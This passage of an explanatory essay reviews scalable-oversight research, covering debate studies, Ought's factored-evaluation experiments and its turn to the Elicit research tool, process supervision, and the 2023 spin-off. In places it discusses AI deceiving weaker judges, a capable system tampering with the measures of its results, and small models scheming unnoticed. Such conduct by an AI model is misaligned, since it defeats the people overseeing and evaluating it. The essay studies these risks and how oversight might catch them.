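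A critic doesn't always help a judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. In three pairs, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In the other two it made no difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its points instead of summarising them. Further rounds after the first critique added no measurable benefit. Long exchanges may matter less when a judge can see the whole problem and check an objection directly.

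*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that debate made human judges more accurate. Its experiments had 507 participants in total. Judges chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic, read a debate between two copies of a strong model, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single AI adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance.

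The same study gives some support to Ought's plan for ensembling. When the researchers combined people's answers by vote, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not help. Voting did not significantly improve the accuracy of AI judges. Everyone who voted had read a whole debate, however, so this too tests a method related to factored evaluation, not factored evaluation itself.

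More judgments can improve a result even if splitting the problem doesn't. Ought's film study had 1,552 judgments at depth 2 and 344 at depth 1, so even a clear advantage for depth 2 would have been hard to interpret. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) controls for this by comparing critiques of critiques with a majority vote that takes the same total effort. The critiquing is recursive, but each critic works on the whole answer or critique.

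Two recent studies come closer to what Ought was doing. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) tests a system that checks scientific claims by splitting them into subclaims and keeping an organised record of the evidence for each. Its agreement score was 0.77 on a sample of 200 claims. A system with the same subclaims and search tools but no such record scored 0.60, or 0.63 when it was also given the same extracted facts. This is decomposed evaluation, but since both systems had the subclaims, the comparison shows the value of keeping organised records rather than of splitting the claim.

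*FormalJudge* (2026) splits the judging differently. A language model extracts simple facts from the record of what an AI system did, and a logic program works out the verdict from them. The study paired judges and AI systems of four sizes to see whether small models could detect deception by larger ones. With this method, a judge with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) was far better at detecting deception by systems ten times its size than the best method that relied on a language model alone. This tests part of factored evaluation, because the judge handles small pieces and never weighs the whole case. But the method has no rival experts choosing what to dispute, and it still depends on the model extracting the small facts correctly. If the model reads "rich kids" as "teenagers", for example, the logic program will reason from a false fact.

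## Why Ought turned to Elicit and what became of it

The film study was the last experiment with human judges that Ought reported. It came out in January 2020, so most of the work probably took place in 2019. *What we do and why* (2019) describes Ought's plan in October 2019 to test trees one level deep and build up from those. After the film study, Ought still hoped to reach trees five levels deep and claims about whole collections of books. In February 2020 it described its work as small in scale and "mostly with human experts". Its next research report, in November 2020, was about forecasting software.

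### From forecasts to literature reviews

The software, Elicit, began as a tool for judgmental forecasting, which means predicting things for which there is too little data to train a model, such as an election or a product launch. To predict what SpaceX would be worth in 2030, a user could divide the possible values into ranges, give each a probability and add notes. Elicit drew the resulting curve and listed other beliefs that followed from these probabilities, which helped the user notice mistakes.

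Nobody can score a forecast about 2030 until 2030, so forecasting raised the problem Ought had worked on from the start. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* calls forecasting a "proving ground" for delegating thinking to machines. Ought expected language models to supply more and more of the reasoning, until they could suggest how to split up a whole question. Users would then check the parts, even when they couldn't evaluate the whole.

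While working on forecasting, Ought came to think that many forecasts lacked good research, which better forecasting software wouldn't supply. By December 2020 it was inviting people to test a research assistant based on GPT-3. It then spent about seven months building a version for literature reviews, in which a researcher finds and summarises the existing studies on a question. Before that version launched, about 30 percent of the researchers signing up said they most needed help with literature reviews.

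Ought's *Elicit*, a plan from April 2022, describes how Elicit's literature review combined about ten subtasks. These included ranking papers by how likely they were to answer the user's question, summarising each abstract in a sentence, extracting details such as who took part in a study, and looking for later papers that criticised the study's methods. About 1,500 people used Elicit each month at the time, and about 10,000 did by August.

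### Ought's reasons for the change

Ought explained the change most fully in its *AMA*, where staff answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2022. They said that choosing the right task for the early experiments had been about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. Ought could have asked people to judge arguments about essays, exam questions, film reviews or forecasts, and had no good way to decide between them. That made failures hard to interpret, and the findings seemed "brittle" and unlikely to hold for other tasks.

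A product would help with this because Ought would know where it intended to use the method. For example, if researchers needed to know how far to trust a clinical trial, it was worth studying how to split up that question. Ought's staff also liked building things, and Ought thought that alignment research would eventually have to move from theory to working systems and that some groups should develop the two together.

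These reasons are sensible, but Ought gave them more than two years after the change, and they may make the decision look tidier than it was. A product also only partly solves the problem of choosing tasks, because users bring the questions they need answered, and those may not be the ones that would show whether factored evaluation works.

Owain Evans, one of the researchers on the film study, had shared it on LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020). Wei Dai wrote the only comment on the post, and nobody replied to it there. He said the experiments "do not seem very conclusive", noted that the further experiments Ought had talked about never seemed to appear, and asked what had happened and what it implied for alignment schemes that depend on factored cognition.

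In 2022 Ought explained what happened, but not whether factored evaluation can work. If Ought couldn't tell a bad method from a badly chosen task, its disappointing results are weak evidence against the method and no evidence for it. When someone asked in August 2022 whether anyone was still researching factored cognition outside Elicit, Ought wasn't sure, but it named three people at New York University, OpenAI and DeepMind who were interested in working on it.

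### Process supervision

Ought built Elicit around process supervision, which means checking and rewarding the steps of a system's reasoning instead of only its final result. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected the telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them, even though they had no earlier launches of it to learn from.

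In the August session, Ought applied the idea to whether a clinical trial was double-blind, splitting the question roughly as follows.

- Were the participants unaware of who was getting the treatment?
  - Was there a placebo?
    - Which paragraphs are about placebos?
    - Does this particular paragraph report one?
  - Did participants know whether they were in the placebo group?
- Were the researchers unaware as well?

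A small model can answer the question about one paragraph. It might return a confidence level and point to the phrases it relied on, and a person could check those in a few seconds. With outcome supervision, developers would instead train one model on many papers with known answers, adjusting it in whatever way made it right more often. The model might become very accurate, but nobody would know how it got from the paper to the answer.

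Ought believed that process supervision was better for questions such as what a policy will do over thirty years, because there are no outcomes to train on. It also considered process supervision safer, because a very capable system trained only on its final score might tamper with whatever measures the results. Ought argued that tampering is less likely if developers understand every part of the system and train each one to do its own job well.

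Ought called Elicit an implementation of factored cognition. More exactly, it was close to factored generation, which Ought had left behind in March 2019. It did so partly because it wanted to use systems trained end to end (as a whole, on their final results), as long as people could evaluate what they produced. By 2022 Ought was arguing that developers should do as little end-to-end training as possible. Its safeguard had shifted from people's evaluation of the answer to the way the system produced it.

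In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) applied process supervision to three tasks from Elicit. A developer started with a simple split, such as finding the section of a paper that mentions a placebo and then describing the placebo. The developer ran this on papers with known answers and checked why it failed, for example whether the system had found the wrong section or misread the right one. The developer then repaired the step that failed and tried again.

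On papers set aside for testing, accuracy rose from 25 to 65 percent for describing placebos and from 53 to 70 percent for evaluating whether participants had followed the treatment. On questions about language-processing papers, it rose from 38 to 69 percent. Developers could also repair a step by rewriting its instructions or giving the model more context, so the figures don't show how much of the gain came from splitting the task.

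### What Elicit couldn't test

The supervisor in that study was the developer, who always had the correct answer. In Ought's earlier contests, the judge didn't have it, and a malicious expert was trying to make the wrong answer win. Elicit's models make mistakes, but no malicious expert is looking for a misleading quotation that will get a false claim past the user. A user who doubts what Elicit reports about a paper can also read the paper.

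That is what a researcher wants from a research tool, but it leaves out the situation that worried Christiano, in which the person can't check the answer and the system has an incentive to mislead. Even if every user rightly trusted Elicit, that would not show that factored evaluation can handle that situation.

Ought intended to return to the problem. Its April 2022 plan included a prototype of debate about scientific claims. Ought also hoped to learn something about how people could supervise advanced AI from helping novices reach the same judgments as experts. A tutorial it released later that year taught programmers, among other things, to build debates between language models. But Ought's list of publications, *Updates*, includes no report on the debate prototype or on a study of novices and experts.

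### Objections to building a product

One worry was that Elicit would help people build powerful AI sooner. In April 2022 Ought conceded on the Effective Altruism Forum that Elicit would advance AI capabilities somewhat, but expected it to reduce the risk overall. Ought argued that if Elicit was useful enough to speed up capabilities research much, it should be very useful for safety research too. Ought also argued that Elicit would draw developers toward a safer way of building AI.

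The argument about usefulness doesn't settle the matter. If Elicit saves everyone who works on AI two hours a week, and most of them work on capabilities, most of the saved time goes to capabilities. A reader of the April plan also found Elicit far more useful for general machine learning than for alignment, because much alignment research appears on forums that Elicit didn't seem to search. Ought admitted that it wasn't supporting safety research very well yet and said it was working on this.

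In the August session, a reader suggested that the small models inside Elicit might be misaligned, and that many of them together might pursue a task very effectively in a way nobody intended. Ought replied that smaller models are less likely to scheme unnoticed and are easier for researchers to inspect, and that narrow tasks make it easier to collect good feedback and search for failures. Ought also said its case for safety didn't depend on Elicit only giving advice, since for a very capable AI there is little difference between advising and acting.

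This answer works better for the individual steps than for the whole, since every step in a literature review could be accurate and the review could still mislead because the subquestions were wrong. The answer also depends on small models being good enough. If a larger model does every step better, a company has a strong reason to use it, and much of the safety advantage disappears.

Readers of *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* made a similar point about commercial pressure. Ought had suggested that an advanced system might keep itself understandable by rejecting changes that blurred the roles of its parts. One reader asked why the people running such a system would want that rule when they could get better results by training the whole system on its final score. Ought expected this pressure too, but hoped that if early advanced AI caused trouble, people would switch to process supervision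 for the most important uses, provided someone had already worked out how. Another reader doubted that a system with many hand-designed steps would be easier to make safe, since large programs written by people also fail in unpredictable ways.

Ought itself pointed out that serving users could conflict with doing research. An impressive research result might not be useful to customers, and Ought might learn nothing about alignment from building a feature they wanted. Sometimes the best way to improve the product might be simply to use a bigger model. Ought thought that the product and the research had helped each other on balance, but that it had to manage the tension actively. It said good choices would probably be harder to make "if we were a for-profit".

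### The 2023 spin-off

About a year later, Elicit became a for-profit company. Ought had relied on donations until then. By July 2022 it had received $5 million from the Future Fund, a philanthropy financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which was more than Open Philanthropy had given it in total. FTX went bankrupt that November, and the fund collapsed with it. Ought could not raise venture capital instead, because a nonprofit has no shares to sell.

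In September 2023 Ought announced that it had sold its intellectual property to a new company, also called Elicit, and that most of its staff had moved there. Elicit is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits to a public purpose. Ought received an equity stake in it. The announcement doesn't include the size of the stake or the price of the intellectual property.

Ought's board decided to sell. Its members were Christiano, Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who works on risks to humanity's future. According to the board, none of them had a conflict of interest in the new company, and they had an independent valuation and advice from nonprofit lawyers. They believed the sale was the best way to pursue Ought's mission because it would let Elicit raise money and grow. They also thought the stake made the sale financially prudent for Ought.

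Elicit raised $9 million in that first round, led by the venture capital firm Fifty Years. Individual investors included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Tom Preston-Werner, a co-founder of GitHub. By then, more than 200,000 researchers used Elicit each month, roughly twenty times as many as in August 2022.

The board expected Ought to do very little for the next few years, but said the nonprofit might resume activities if Elicit, its former product, did well and returned profits to its investors.

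### Elicit and Ought in 2026

In February 2025 Elicit raised another $22 million, at a valuation of $100 million. It reported more than 400,000 monthly users and planned to expand from academic research to decisions in companies and other organisations. Elicit now advertises that over 5 million researchers trust it, but it doesn't give a period for that number, so the number can't be compared with the monthly figures.

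Many of its announcements in the summer of 2026 concerned the Research Agent, which gathers evidence from journals, databases and a customer's own documents and turns it into reports, tables, figures and calculations. Customers can also write down a research method, including which sources to check and what to ask, and share it with colleagues as a "Skill". Like process supervision, this makes the steps explicit. But Mohanty and Annamalai (2026), in *AI-powered research is now multiplayer*, recommend Skills as a way for teams to reuse expertise and don't mention safety.

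In 2022, Ought told a reader that about 10 percent of Elicit's statements misrepresented their source, which it called "obviously still unacceptable". Accuracy has improved since then, but it is harder to say by how much. Elicit calls itself the most accurate AI product for scientific research and reports that it beat five other search systems at finding papers that biomedical experts rely on, but it ran that comparison itself. Finding the right papers is also a different skill from reporting their contents correctly. A UBC Wiki guide for health librarians repeats Elicit's claim to cut the time needed for systematic reviews by up to 80 percent, and says the tool might help librarians but that the AI behind it raises concerns.

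Elicit did publish some research in Ought's old field after the spin-off. *Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023) tested a way of splitting up the job of checking AI-written summaries, and used it to count hallucinations, or statements that the sources didn't support, in summaries of several academic papers. GPT-4 averaged 0.84 hallucinations per summary, which fell to 0.46 after the model corrected itself using the same kind of split-up criticism. Claude 2's average fell from 1.55 to 0.95. These are estimates, since the checking method was only 76.2 percent accurate on a standard test. This research is closer to factored evaluation than most of the work on Elicit because it aims to judge an answer that already exists, although it has no malicious expert.

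Stuhlmüller also continued to post about alignment on LessWrong, including a post on whether GPT-3.5 can judge debates between copies of the stronger GPT-4o, which is close to the question Ought was asking in 2019. Elicit's recent evaluations are about finding papers and making decisions in drug development. Elicit promotes scale, accuracy and sentence-level citations on its home page, which doesn't mention alignment or factored cognition.

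Ought shows no sign of having resumed work. Its list of updates ends with the spin-off, and the newest posts on its home page date from 2022. The page still has a request for donations to support Ought's work on AI alignment.
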